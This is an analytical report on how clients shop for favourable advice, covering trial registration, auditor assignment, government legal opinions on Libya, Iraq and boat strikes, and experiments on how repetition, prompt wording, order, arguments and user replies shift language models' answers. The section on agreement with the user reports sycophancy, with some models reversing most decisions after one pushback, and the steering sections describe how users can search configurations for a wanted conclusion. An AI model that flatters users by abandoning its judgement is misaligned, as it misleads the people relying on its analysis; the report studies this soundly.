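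Their tables show that 12 of the 25 later trials began before the law that created the registry, so those trials can't have registered before they started. Fewer of the later trials also measured something indirect, such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery (4 of 25, compared with 16 of the 30 earlier ones). Treatments can often shift these measures without preventing deaths. But this change doesn't explain the fall in the share of trials finding a benefit, because that share also fell among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

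But a broader comparison, *Association Between Trial Registration and Positive Study Findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017), found little evidence that registered trials reported fewer positive results than unregistered ones. It looked at trials published in December 2012, which removes most differences due to date. Trials whose researchers choose to register may differ in other ways, so this isn't conclusive either, but it makes it unlikely that registration alone explains a fall from 57% to 8%.

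Registering a study in advance seems to matter less than registering a complete plan for analysing its data. In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur and Cook checked 15,992 test results from randomised trials in 15 economics journals for signs of p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until its result counts as statistically significant. Registered studies showed about as much p-hacking as unregistered ones, but those that also had a complete analysis plan showed significantly less. According to the published version of the paper, many registrations contain no such plan, or one too vague to limit what researchers do once they have the data.

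Researchers also depart from what they registered. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites a review of 27 studies in which a median of 31% of trials published a different primary outcome from the one they had registered. Other researchers register late or not at all. In *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, which covered trials of stomach, bowel and liver treatments, 63 of the 312 registered trials were registered retrospectively. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* found that a quarter of trials without industry sponsors had not registered in advance, more than ten years after leading medical journals made advance registration a condition of publication.

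The registry does at least let outsiders catch a changed outcome, because anyone can compare a trial's registered outcome with its published one. Investors can't similarly compare the question a company first asked its auditor with the one the auditor finally answered.

### What each remedy leaves in the client's hands

| Remedy | What the client loses | What the client can still do |
|---|---|---|
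| Rotation | Tenure: it can't keep a compliant advisor indefinitely | Choose each successor, and often switch early |
| Assignment | The choice of advisor | Influence what the advisor sees, and press for a better answer |
| Registration in advance | Freedom to change the method after seeing the result | Choose a favourable method beforehand, or register a vague one |

Assigning Broadview an auditor would have stopped its search for a willing one, whereas a ten-year rotation limit would not have. Registration would have put Broadview's question on record, but the company could still have asked every firm the same question and kept the refusals quiet, unless the rule also required it to report every answer.

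Advance registration works best when trying out the method first is expensive. Few researchers can afford to run a large heart trial in secret, see which outcome looks best, and then register a second trial, but someone using an AI system could run a secret test and register a second one in an afternoon.

How well assignment works also depends on who decides what the advisor is asked. The Gujarat auditors had to measure a fixed list of pollutants and report them in a standard format, so the plants couldn't ask for a more convenient test. But the plants knew when their auditors were coming, under both the old system and the new one. Duflo and colleagues point out that a plant could run its filters harder or its boilers more gently that day, and even an honest, randomly assigned auditor would then record less pollution than usual.

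## Case histories of governments choosing among legal opinions

A government that wants legal backing for a policy usually chooses which lawyers to ask and supplies most of the facts. Nobody assigns it a lawyer the way Gujarat assigned auditors to factories. In the United States, the main restraint on shopping for legal opinions is the custom that one office's opinion settles the question.

### How one office came to have the last word

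The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) is a small group of lawyers in the Justice Department, headed by a political appointee. Since 1789 the law has required the Attorney General to answer legal questions from the president and heads of departments, and later Attorneys General delegated most of this work to OLC. *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield*, a legal commentary, traces the office's authority to the president's constitutional power to decide what the law means for the executive branch. OLC exercises that power on the president's behalf, so the president can overrule the office.

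*Libya, "Hostilities," the Office of Legal Counsel* (Morrison, 2011) describes the customs that make the opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) valuable. OLC asks the affected agencies for their views, then gives its own best view of the law, which is a higher standard than finding an argument that a lawyer could defend. The rest of the executive branch treats the answer as binding unless the Attorney General or the president overrules it, which almost never happens. Presidents accept this because it makes OLC's approval credible. If a White House relied only on its own counsel, Congress and the press would ask whether it had consulted OLC and what OLC had said. This is the unravelling that economists predict for credit ratings, in which a missing opinion looks bad because everybody knows it should be there.

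The "best view" standard is newer than the custom of deference. According to *Executive Branch Crisis Lawyering and the "Best View"* (Goldsmith, 2018), a former head of OLC first set it out at length in 2000, and the office adopted written versions in 2005 and 2010. The 2005 version told lawyers to concentrate on the original meaning of the Constitution, while the 2010 version let them draw on a wider range of sources. OLCs following different versions could therefore honestly reach different answers. A president may change the office's opinions by appointing new lawyers, without pressuring anyone.

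Unlike audit firms, OLC does not answer to an outside regulator. *Reforming Lawyers into Irrelevance* (Margulies, 2012) explains that courts often never rule on the hardest questions OLC decides, because nobody has standing to sue or judges consider the matter political. State bar authorities can discipline lawyers for misconduct, but they don't review OLC's opinions. Law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed replacing the office with a tribunal of nine judges serving twelve-year terms. Morrison objected that letting an executive office bind the president would raise massive constitutional problems. If the president could ignore the tribunal, it would have no more authority than OLC and no tradition behind it.

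In February 2025 President Trump's executive order on agency accountability turned part of the custom into a written rule. It made the legal opinions of the president and the Attorney General controlling for every employee of the executive branch, including those at agencies that had been largely independent. Employees may not present a contrary reading as the position of the United States without permission. The order makes it harder for a department to follow a lawyer whose opinion it prefers to the Attorney General's. A president can still seek out a favorable opinion, because the president's own opinion is also controlling and the order doesn't require the president to ask the Office of Legal Counsel first.

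### Libya, 2011

On March 19, 2011, President Obama ordered air strikes on Libya without approval from Congress. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) concluded in an opinion dated April 1 that he could begin the operation on his own authority. But the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law, requires a president to end unauthorised "hostilities" after 60 days, and that deadline fell on May 20.

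Jack Goldsmith's account of what followed relies mainly on a 2015 book by the reporter Charlie Savage. Around May 10 the White House counsel, Bob Bauer, warned Obama about the deadline. The Pentagon's top lawyer, Jeh Johnson, implied that air strikes could not lawfully continue beyond it. He thought the administration would have a stronger case if American forces went back to refuelling and surveillance. OLC's acting head, Caroline Krass, and the top lawyer at the National Security Council appeared to agree. But without American weapons, the other NATO aircraft would have been in much greater danger.

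Bauer and his staff then developed another reading with Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser. They argued that Congress in 1973 had been thinking of wars like Vietnam, and that a limited campaign with little risk to American troops did not amount to "hostilities". Obama accepted this reading and the strikes went on. Morrison cites a newspaper report that by late June American warplanes had hit Libyan air defences about 60 times since NATO took command, and drones had fired missiles at Libyan forces about 30 times.

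Morrison was more worried about how Obama got the advice than about the advice itself. Ordinarily, OLC would have collected the departments' views and written an answer. According to press reports, the White House instead told the departments' lawyers to send their views to Bauer, who passed them to the president. Obama then treated OLC's opinion as one of several, with no presumption in its favour. Morrison didn't fully trust these reports, which he presumed came from officials with their own agendas, and he acknowledged that OLC might have seen the other departments' views earlier.

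### Whether Obama was shopping

Critics thought that Obama had looked for lawyers who would say yes. Press reports, if accurate, give that view a good deal of support. The office that normally decides such questions had given an unwelcome answer, the White House used an unusual procedure, and one of the two senior lawyers who gave the answer it wanted was the president's own counsel.

The defence is that presidents are entitled to hear all the arguments and decide. The Constitution doesn't require an Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), as Morrison accepts. Two other law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, thought OLC's proper job was to supply a legal justification for the president's important policies, and that if it refused, the president could treat it as "just another adviser".

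Bauer later made a more careful version of this case, according to Jack Goldsmith's summary. Bauer argued that in a national security crisis there is often no single best view of the law, and that lawyers' disagreements can be as much about policy as about law. He concluded that the White House counsel should lead the discussion and may offer any "reasonable" position that supports the president's aims, provided that the lawyers hold it in good faith and the government explains it publicly. Goldsmith agreed that lawyers stretch the law further in a crisis, but didn't think it followed that they should adopt a lower standard or put the White House in charge.

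Bauer's standard would also make a favourable opinion much less informative to Congress. Contested questions about war powers nearly always have a reasonable argument on each side, so a president who needed only a reasonable argument would nearly always find one.

Obama seems to have chosen Koh's answer because it was favourable, though he may also have found Koh's argument more persuasive. But opinion shopping also involves hiding the choice, and the administration hid this one only partly and briefly. It explained its reading to Congress in mid-June, and Koh defended that reading in testimony, but the press, not the administration, revealed OLC's disagreement.

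Morrison's main warning was that if presidents made a habit of this, OLC would start to tilt its advice towards what they wanted, to stay relevant. Outsiders would also suspect that the White House cited OLC only when it had said yes, and they would discount even its honest opinions.

### The interrogation opinions

In 2002, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) gave the White House the answer it wanted, so the White House did not need to bypass it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA wanted to use harsh methods on captured members of al-Qaeda, but federal law made torture a crime. John Yoo, a lawyer at OLC, wrote most of a memo to the White House counsel, which OLC's head, Jay Bybee, signed on August 1, 2002. Under the memo's definition, physical pain was torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure. A companion memo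 to the CIA approved particular techniques, including waterboarding.

OLC's usual customs gave little protection. A small circle of lawyers worked in secret, without the normal consultation across departments. *The Obama War Powers Legacy* (Ingber, 2016) summarises the common criticism that lawyers manipulated the process to stifle dissent, or gave in to pressure to do so.

Jack Goldsmith took over OLC in October 2003. He withdrew the August 2002 memo to the White House in June 2004, shortly after the press published it, and then left the office. This shows that when an office issues binding opinions, a later head can correct its mistakes. But in 2005 OLC issued new opinions that again allowed waterboarding, and the remaining CIA interrogation opinions stayed in force until the Obama administration withdrew them in 2009.

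The lawyers faced few formal consequences. The Justice Department's internal ethics office recommended in July 2009 that state authorities consider disciplining Yoo, but a senior department official overruled it in January 2010. A former prisoner's suit for damages against Yoo failed on appeal in 2012.

Margulies thought the opinions deserved condemnation but opposed formal sanctions, partly because government lawyers had been reading laws aggressively since the country's founding. In 1940, for example, Attorney General Robert Jackson interpreted several statutes very loosely to let President Roosevelt send old destroyers to Britain. But Jackson gave his opinion as part of a public debate, and within months Congress had passed a law approving aid to Britain. Congress and the public couldn't approve or reject OLC's reading in 2002 because they didn't know about it.

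The same department did refuse the White House in 2004. The Attorney General, his deputy and Jack Goldsmith would not certify a secret surveillance programme that they considered illegal. According to Morrison, the White House threatened to go ahead anyway, and backed down only when nearly all of the department's leaders were ready to resign.

### Lord Goldsmith's advice on Iraq

Britain's Attorney General is both the government's chief legal adviser and a member of the government. Lord Goldsmith, no relation to Jack Goldsmith, held the post in 2003. The Iraq Inquiry, an official investigation chaired by Sir John Chilcot, published the fullest account of Lord Goldsmith's advice in 2016.

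In January 2003 Lord Goldsmith gave Tony Blair, the prime minister, a draft opinion that the United Nations Security Council's latest resolution, 1441, was not enough for Britain to invade Iraq lawfully without a further decision by the council. Over the next few weeks Goldsmith heard the opposite case from Britain's ambassador to the United Nations and from American government lawyers, who told him what the negotiators had meant by the text.

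On March 7, 2003, Lord Goldsmith, the attorney general, gave Blair his formal advice on invading Iraq. He said the safest course was to get another UN resolution, but there was a "reasonable case" that Britain could lawfully act without one. He warned that he could not be confident a court would agree. The head of the armed forces and the civil service both wanted a plainer answer. By March 13 Goldsmith had concluded that the "better view" was that an invasion would be lawful.

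That conclusion held only if Iraq had committed further serious breaches of Resolution 1441. Lord Goldsmith's office asked Blair to confirm that it had, and the prime minister's office replied on March 15 that this was his "unequivocal view". Two days later Lord Goldsmith published a short written answer in Parliament that gave the legal basis for war but none of the doubts. The cabinet saw this answer but not the formal advice. The House of Commons approved the invasion on March 18.

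The inquiry took no position on whether the war was legal, but called the way the government decided there was a legal basis "far from satisfactory". It could not tell what evidence Blair's assurance about Iraq's breaches was based on. It also thought ministers should have asked Lord Goldsmith for written advice explaining the legal basis and the risk of a challenge.

Blair kept the same Attorney General, who over two months went from advising that an invasion without a further resolution would be unlawful, to saying there was a reasonable case that it would be lawful, to saying that it would be lawful. He may have changed his mind honestly, since he had learned more about the negotiations and had good reason to give soldiers a clear answer. But the Foreign Office's legal adviser, Sir Michael Wood, had consistently advised that such an invasion would be unlawful, and the foreign secretary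 had rejected his advice. Wood's deputy, Elizabeth Wilmshurst, resigned over the war. When members of Parliament voted, they knew the Attorney General's final answer but not how recently he had reached it or how close he thought the question was.

### Strikes on suspected drug boats

On September 2, 2025, the US military began attacking boats that the Trump administration says carry drugs through the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. By late October 2026, the strikes had killed at least 238 people in 79 operations, according to a count by the research group InSight Crime cited in Ramirez (2026), *U.S. Judge Demands Identification of Those with Access to Military Strike Justification*. The administration defends the strikes by citing an unreleased memo from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC).

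The memo's existence and date are well established. In a sworn declaration, the U.S. government (2026) dates it September 5, three days after the first strike. However, the Washington Examiner's *DOJ memo says US troops safe from prosecution over smuggling boat strikes* cites a Washington Post report that the administration asked for the opinion in July. OLC may have advised orally before the first strike and written the memo afterwards. In that case, the advice could have influenced the decision, but the written reasons came too late to do so.

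There is no public evidence that the administration got a refusal from one office and then tried another. *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (Stein, Kaufman and colleagues, 2026), a brief from the civil liberties groups suing for the memo, quotes testimony from Charles Young, a former Pentagon lawyer, that the opinion came out of a working group with lawyers from the CIA, the White House, the military and several departments. The brief also cites a press report that this "restricted" group was unanimous. Yet The Intercept (2025) reported that senior military and civilian lawyers had questioned whether the proposed strikes were legal. Both reports could be true if the doubters were outside the group, but nobody has shown that the administration chose the group's members for their views.

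The memo shows why officials value a binding opinion. *DOJ drafts legal opinion backing immunity for US troops* (Reuters, 2025) cites sources who said the Justice Department's justification treats personnel who take part in the strikes as immune from prosecution. The legal basis for such a promise, *Golden Shield* explains, is that the government can't fairly tell people an act is legal and later punish them for it, even if its advice was wrong. Representative Jim Himes, a senior Democrat who had seen the memo, said an OLC opinion backed by a unanimous group of lawyers seemed enough to "tick the box for military officers".

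The U.S. government (2026) has argued in court that legal advice is only one of many inputs into a decision to use force. Judge Paul Engelmayer did not accept this as a reason for secrecy. On September 30, 2026, he found that the Defense Department had treated the memo as its effective law on the strikes, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026). He rejected two of the government's privilege claims and told it to give him the memo to read in private. In late October he ordered it to tell him confidentially who had read the memo, when and why. The docket in the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* lists no release of the memo through November 18.

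The administration was quicker to publish its opinion on Venezuela. OLC finished that memo on December 23, 2025, and US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro on January 3. Ten days later the Justice Department released a heavily redacted version (Pompilio 2026, *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*). Contributors to Just Security, a national security law site, noted that OLC had relied heavily on the president's own determinations of fact and law, much as Lord Goldsmith had relied on Blair's word about Iraq. A lawyer can give an honest opinion based on facts the client supplies, but the client has then partly determined the conclusion.

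### How well the safeguards worked

When one office issues binding legal opinions, a president has fewer lawyers to try. Bypassing that office is also easier to notice, which probably explains why Morrison found few attempts to bypass OLC. But the White House then has only one office to win over, and the president appoints its head. The 2004 refusal succeeded because senior lawyers were willing to give up their jobs, which no rule can guarantee.

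Written reasons helped mainly after the decision had been made. Jack Goldsmith could examine the interrogation memo and withdraw it because OLC had put its argument in writing, and the Iraq Inquiry could compare Lord Goldsmith's formal advice with his answer to Parliament. Morrison suggested that before a president prefers another lawyer's view to OLC's, that lawyer should have to write it down. The president could still choose that view, but some arguments that sound acceptable in a meeting look much weaker in writing.

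Ingber argues that respect for earlier opinions holds back a president who wants to claim a new power, but protects the claim once a president has made it. Libya is an example. In the autumn of 2025 OLC's head, T. Elliot Gaiser, told members of Congress that the 60-day limit did not apply to the boat strikes, as Euronews (2025) reported. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, his rationale was one that the Obama administration had used for Libya. OLC had reportedly rejected that argument in 2011, but its head could now use it as a precedent. Later presidents may not need to shop for a doubtful opinion if an earlier president has already obtained it that way.

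Reports to Congress have been a weaker check than one might expect. Senators began to see the boat-strike memo at the end of October 2025, and members and their staff could read it by mid-November. Senator Tim Kaine told the Senate that the memo misquoted founding-era documents and got the president's war powers wrong, but he could not show the public the text, and the strikes continued. Even the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock depends on how the executive branch reads the law. As the 2026 war with Iran neared that limit, the White House told Congress that the clock had stopped because a ceasefire had ended the hostilities. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* disputes this argument.

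Publication seems to be the most useful of these safeguards, since it lets people who don't work for the client check the reasoning. Even Bauer made public explanation a condition of his looser standard. But a government can publish a final opinion and still hide the earlier ones, as Blair's did. A later inquiry can recover the whole sequence by demanding drafts and questioning witnesses. The Iraq Inquiry did this well, but its report came thirteen years after the decision.

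### How the cases came to light

| Advice | When the public learned of it | How | When the text became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLC's interrogation memo, August 2002 | June 2004, after 22 months | Leak | June 2004, but the companion memo on techniques only in April 2009 |
| Lord Goldsmith's formal advice, March 2003 | April 2005, after 25 months | Leak, then official release | April 2005, but the January 2003 draft only in 2010 |
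| OLC's reported view on Libya, May 2011 | June 2011, after about a month | Leak | Not published |
| OLC's boat-strike memo, September 2025 | October 2025, after a month | Leak | Still secret in mid-November 2026 |

In every case, the public found out because somebody talked to the press. That makes these cases a poor sample. People are more likely to leak when they objected to a decision and lost the argument, so a search for a favorable opinion would probably stay secret if it didn't anger any of the lawyers involved. All four cases also concern war or the treatment of prisoners, which reporters watch closely. If a fisheries ministry asked three lawyers about a quota and kept the answer it liked, probably no one would find out.

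Successful restraint is even harder to see, because a president who drops a plan after a quiet warning from OLC causes no scandal and often leaves no document. Morrison points out that OLC's written refusals therefore understate how much it constrains the White House. Researchers who study auditing have the same trouble counting companies that decided not to switch auditors.

These histories can't show how often governments shop for legal opinions, or whether making one office's opinions binding reduces the practice, but they can disprove sweeping claims. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) does not always give presidents what they want, since it refused in 2004 and reportedly did so again in 2011. Giving one office final authority also doesn't guarantee independent advice, because OLC approved waterboarding in 2002.

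These cases also show that exposure depended heavily on the advisors. Lawyers remember what they advised, and some resign or testify about it. An official can delete an AI system's unwelcome answer, and unless a colleague saw it or the system kept a log, nobody else will know it existed.

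## Controlled tests of how configuration changes an AI system's answer

Deleting an unwelcome answer helps an official only if the AI system will also give a welcome one. The system's answers can vary at random between runs, and they can depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two options. A user can also steer the system deliberately by adding instructions or arguments that push it towards one conclusion. Steering usually leaves words in the prompt that a suspicious reader could spot, but repeating a question takes no skill and leaves nothing odd there.

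Researchers have measured these effects in legal disputes, text labelling and simulated surveys. None of these experiments asked a model whether a government should adopt a policy. The newest models tested date from late 2025 and early 2026.

### Repeating an identical question

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested three large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on 500 US federal appeals decided by two-to-one votes. Another model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names to make the tested models less likely to recognise it. The researchers then asked each tested model, all from late 2024, which side should win. They repeated each question 20 times with identical text and the temperature set to zero, which should make answers as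 repeatable as possible.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The companies don't publish enough detail to show why. One likely cause is that servers do the same arithmetic in slightly different orders. This creates tiny rounding differences that sometimes change which word the model picks. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering and doesn't let users lower its temperature, changed its answer on 14 of the 50 questions it was given.

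A question counts as unstable in these figures even if 19 of the 20 answers agreed, and for GPT-4o and Gemini many questions were only just unstable. But someone looking for an endorsement needs only one favorable answer, and on 43% of these disputes a lawyer for either side could have got one from GPT-4o within 20 attempts without changing a word.

A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them, so a reader would have had trouble spotting the lucky ones. The model had just weighed the arguments differently. In one commercial speech case, the outcome depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models sometimes found that it did and sometimes that it didn't. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein argue more generally in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that persuasive legal prose is no longer good evidence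 of careful legal reasoning, because a model can produce the prose without the reasoning. They compare a single chatbot answer to a survey of one person with questions made up on the spot.

Switching models could also change the answer. Any two of the three main models disagreed on 21% to 30% of their answers, and only 24 of the 500 questions were unstable for all three. An official who always gets a no from their usual model might therefore get a yes from another.

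### Changing the format or the order

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, asked models whether an insurance policy covered a loss in each of 138 scenarios. In one, a car policy covers "accessories", and a satnav breaks in an accident. They asked about each scenario in nine formats that should all lead to the same decision. These ranged from simple formats, such as asking whether the driver is covered and giving the options as "yes or no" or "no or yes", to awkward ones, such as asking whether the model disagrees that the driver is not covered.

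Fifteen models each answered 138 scenarios in nine formats. In 2,061 of the 2,070 model-scenario pairs, the model decided both ways at least once. However, most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, and the oldest, GPT-2, dates from 2019. Three of them gave the same answer to every scenario when asked the plain yes-or-no question, so they probably weren't responding to the facts. GPT-4, the most capable model tested, gave the same decision in at least seven of the nine formats for 125 of the 138 scenarios.

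Four formats, three of which asked about disagreement or contained a negative, produced 67% of the minority answers. People also find double negatives hard, so part of this result is ordinary confusion. An official who published such a convoluted question would arouse suspicion. But even without those four formats, the models were unanimous in only a third of cases. Purushothama and colleagues warn that this variation encourages people with a stake in the outcome to go "prompt shopping".

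Newer models are also sensitive to order. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, gave 20 model set-ups the facts of split appeal decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, with one written argument for each side. Swapping the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% to 17% for GPT-5.1 and 16% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed. GPT-5 nano, a small model, changed its decision in 58% of trials at its lowest reasoning setting.

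Some of those changes would have happened anyway. When the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro no arguments and repeated the question, it departed from its usual answer in 8% to 11% of runs, so the 11% of swaps in which it changed its decision may just reflect random variation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from its usual answer in only 3% of runs at its higher reasoning setting but changed its decision in 18% of the swaps, so the order almost certainly affected its decisions.

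### Searching for a wanted finding

The largest experiment concerns labeling text, a task research assistants do. Social scientists increasingly use language models for this, for instance to mark each sentence of a party manifesto as economically left-wing or right-wing. They then test whether the labels differ between groups, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, asked how often the choice of model and prompt would change the conclusion.

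The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from 21 existing datasets and wrote 2,361 hypotheses that a researcher might plausibly test with them. They ran 18 models on each task with five to seven reasonable prompts, all at temperature zero, and collected 13 million labels in total. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o families, which their developers released in 2024 and the first half of 2025. For every hypothesis, the researchers compared the conclusion from the model's labels with the one from human labels, which they treated as correct.

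They defined two measures in terms of Φ, the set of reasonable configurations; θ\*, the correct conclusion; and θ(φ), the conclusion that configuration φ leads to.

- Risk is the probability that θ(φ) differs from θ\* when somebody picks φ at random from Φ.
- A particular wrong conclusion is feasible if at least one φ in Φ leads to it.

Risk applies to an honest researcher who picks one sensible configuration and accepts the result, while feasibility applies to someone who tries every configuration and keeps the one they like.

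| Wrong conclusion | Average risk with GPT-4o | Share of hypotheses for which it was feasible |
|---|---|---|
| A significant effect where human labels show none | 26% | 94.4% |
| No significant effect where human labels show one | 32% | 98.1% |
| A significant effect in the opposite direction | 4% | 68.3% |

As the last row shows, an honest researcher using GPT-4o would rarely have reported a real effect backwards, but a dishonest one with access to all 18 models could have done so for more than two-thirds of the real effects. For over 96% of hypotheses, at least one configuration gave the correct conclusion, so the same search could also find the right answer.

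The 94.4% figure counts false effects in either direction, so someone who needed Conservative manifestos in particular to come out ahead would have succeeded less often. It also includes small, weak models that a careful reviewer might reject. With only the seven best models, producing a false effect was feasible for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no real effect, and hiding a real effect was feasible for 68.1% of those with one.

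The lower figure also shows how much the good models' mistakes overlap. Each of the seven models found a false effect about 27% of the time, and each had at least five prompts. If those 35 attempts had been independent, at least one would have found a false effect more than 99.9% of the time. The actual rate was about 70%, so for some hypotheses no reasonable configuration of a good model produced a false effect. Theory predicts that correlated answers give this protection, but it is far from complete.

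### Why prompts seem not to matter on average

Baumann and colleagues also tried to predict which combinations of hypothesis, model and prompt would give a wrong conclusion. The type of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the variation they could explain, which seems to contradict the findings above. A ministry might cite this as evidence that its choice of prompt was harmless.

The choice of prompt can strongly affect the answer to each question even when every prompt has the same average error rate, so the average doesn't show what someone could find by trying many prompts. Suppose a researcher has ten prompts, and each gives the wrong conclusion on a different tenth of the hypotheses. Every prompt has a 10% error rate, so the choice of prompt doesn't change the overall chance of a mistake. But someone who tries all ten can get a wrong conclusion on every hypothesis.

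The statistic also covers only two broad features of the prompt, whether it included worked examples and whether its instructions were detailed. It leaves out the exact wording, whereas the successful searches covered exact wordings and 18 different models. The statistic holds labelling accuracy constant too, although a better prompt reduces mistakes mainly by improving accuracy. The whole calculation explained only about 15% of the variation in mistakes.

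The task and the result's closeness to the cut-off for statistical significance predicted mistakes much better. The risk of a mistake ranged from 5% for recognising humour to over 65% for classifying ideology with some models, and error rates approached 70% near the significance cut-off. Answers to borderline questions were the easiest to change, just as borderline companies have the most to gain from changing auditors.

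High accuracy did little to prevent wrong conclusions. In one task, some configurations scored 93% on a standard measure of labelling accuracy but still led to wrong conclusions half the time. A few mislabelled texts can change a comparison between two groups if most of them are in one group.

### Simulated survey respondents

Officials might also want evidence that the public supports a policy. Some market research companies now sell panels of simulated respondents, in which a language model is given a description of a person and answers the survey as that person might. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) tested how much the results depend on the set-up.

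His first study simulated 85 real people who had answered questions about racial preferences and about whether the world is just. He built 252 configurations by varying the model, the temperature or reasoning setting, the personal details supplied and how the questions were grouped. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, both from August 2025. Among the real people, the two sets of answers had a weak positive correlation of 0.26. Among the simulated people, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 depending on the configuration.

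Small changes in configuration had large and erratic effects. The most accurate configuration gave a correlation of 0.24 at a temperature of 1. The correlation was −0.18 at a temperature of 1.5, zero at 0.5, and 0.17 at a temperature of zero. Random variation within a configuration can't explain much of the spread, because the configurations at temperature zero alone covered the full range from −0.40 to 0.78.

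However, the human figure is uncertain because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins randomly split the real respondents in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, almost as much as the simulated results differed from the human ones.

Cummins's second study is stronger. It used 500 voters and 66 configurations to repeat part of a well-known 2023 paper that had reported a close match between simulated and real American voters. The original paper's simulation had a correlation of 0.72 with the real pattern of answers. Among the 53 configurations that produced usable results in the new study, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. The configuration with the highest correlation used GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the study, and Cummins found no general advantage for newer models.

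### Steering with instructions and arguments

Coan and Surden's *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025) shows that a short instruction can change how an AI model rules on a case. They told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both older models, to act as a US Supreme Court justice and rule on abortion and on race in university admissions. When no method of interpretation was specified, both models held that states could not ban abortion before a fetus can survive outside the womb, but when told to follow the Constitution's original public meaning, both held that states could.

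The researchers then added a longer account of the same method, in which the original meaning is often unclear and judges may then consider precedent and moral reasoning. Both models went back to their first answer on abortion. On admissions, the short and long versions gave the same result. So a ministry could truthfully tell the public that it had asked for an "originalist" analysis, even if it had chosen the outcome by how it described originalism.

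Counterarguments were even more effective at changing the models' decisions. Coan and Surden gave both models standard objections that any first-year law student could have written, and both reversed their decisions in every case. But they also told the models to rewrite their decisions in light of the objections, which may have encouraged the reversals. Coan and Surden call the exercise an illustration, not a robust experiment.

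Suttle and Lillis tested arguments much more thoroughly. Four models of differing skill wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides of 15 cases. They gave each judging model randomly drawn pairs of arguments, one for each side, always by different writers. If the quality of the writing made no difference, each writer would have won about half the time. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, the better writer won between 63% and 91% of the time. For the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the range was 66% to 79%.

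Some of this was a desirable response to substance. A writer model that had seen the lawyers' arguments from the real case did slightly better against a version of itself that hadn't. The large models also had leanings that didn't depend on the writer. In one version of the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 significantly favoured the same party in 13 of the 15 cases, whoever wrote the arguments. Still, an official who supplies a polished case for closing clinics and a thin one against has a real chance of changing the answer, and can say that the model was given both sides.

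### Agreement with the user

Suttle and Lillis removed one side's argument to measure something close to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They first asked each model to decide a case without arguments, then gave it a strong argument for the opposite result. They tested two versions, one in which the argument came with a fresh copy of the question and one in which it came as the user's reply to the model's earlier answer.

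| Model | Changed its decision: fresh question | Changed its decision: reply to its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 74% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 93% | 69% |

These figures are for each model's higher reasoning setting. The large models from Google and OpenAI mostly kept to their decisions, while the open models, which anyone can download and run, often changed theirs. The two Claude models were far more likely to change their decision when the argument came as a reply to their own answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, though a model may also treat any challenge as a sign that it made a mistake. In this test, an official could have reversed most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's decisions with a single reply.

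When a model is given an argument from each side, it has no single user position to adopt, and Suttle and Lillis think this largely removes the problem. But a model can still judge poorly. GPT-5 nano at its lowest reasoning setting looked unusually hard to persuade when it had both arguments, but its decisions often depended on their order, and it changed its decision in about 80% of the one-sided trials. It had probably failed to tell strong arguments from weak ones, so a model that advocates rarely sway isn't necessarily independent.

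### From labels and lawsuits to policy advice

The labelling results apply almost directly to how governments analyse letters from the public. Suppose a ministry receives 20,000 letters about its plan to close rural clinics and has a model label each one as for or against. If the ministry then reports that older patients are no more opposed than younger ones, it has done what Baumann and colleagues tested, and could probably have reached a different conclusion with another reasonable configuration.

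The 94.4% figure shouldn't be applied to the question of whether to close the clinics, which is a different task. In the labelling study, thousands of small judgements feed into one statistical test, so a few errors can push the result across a sharp cut-off. A policy recommendation is one long answer, with no human labels to check it against. The gap between risk and feasibility does carry over, because a system can give sound advice on average and still leave plenty to choose from for someone who picks among its answers.

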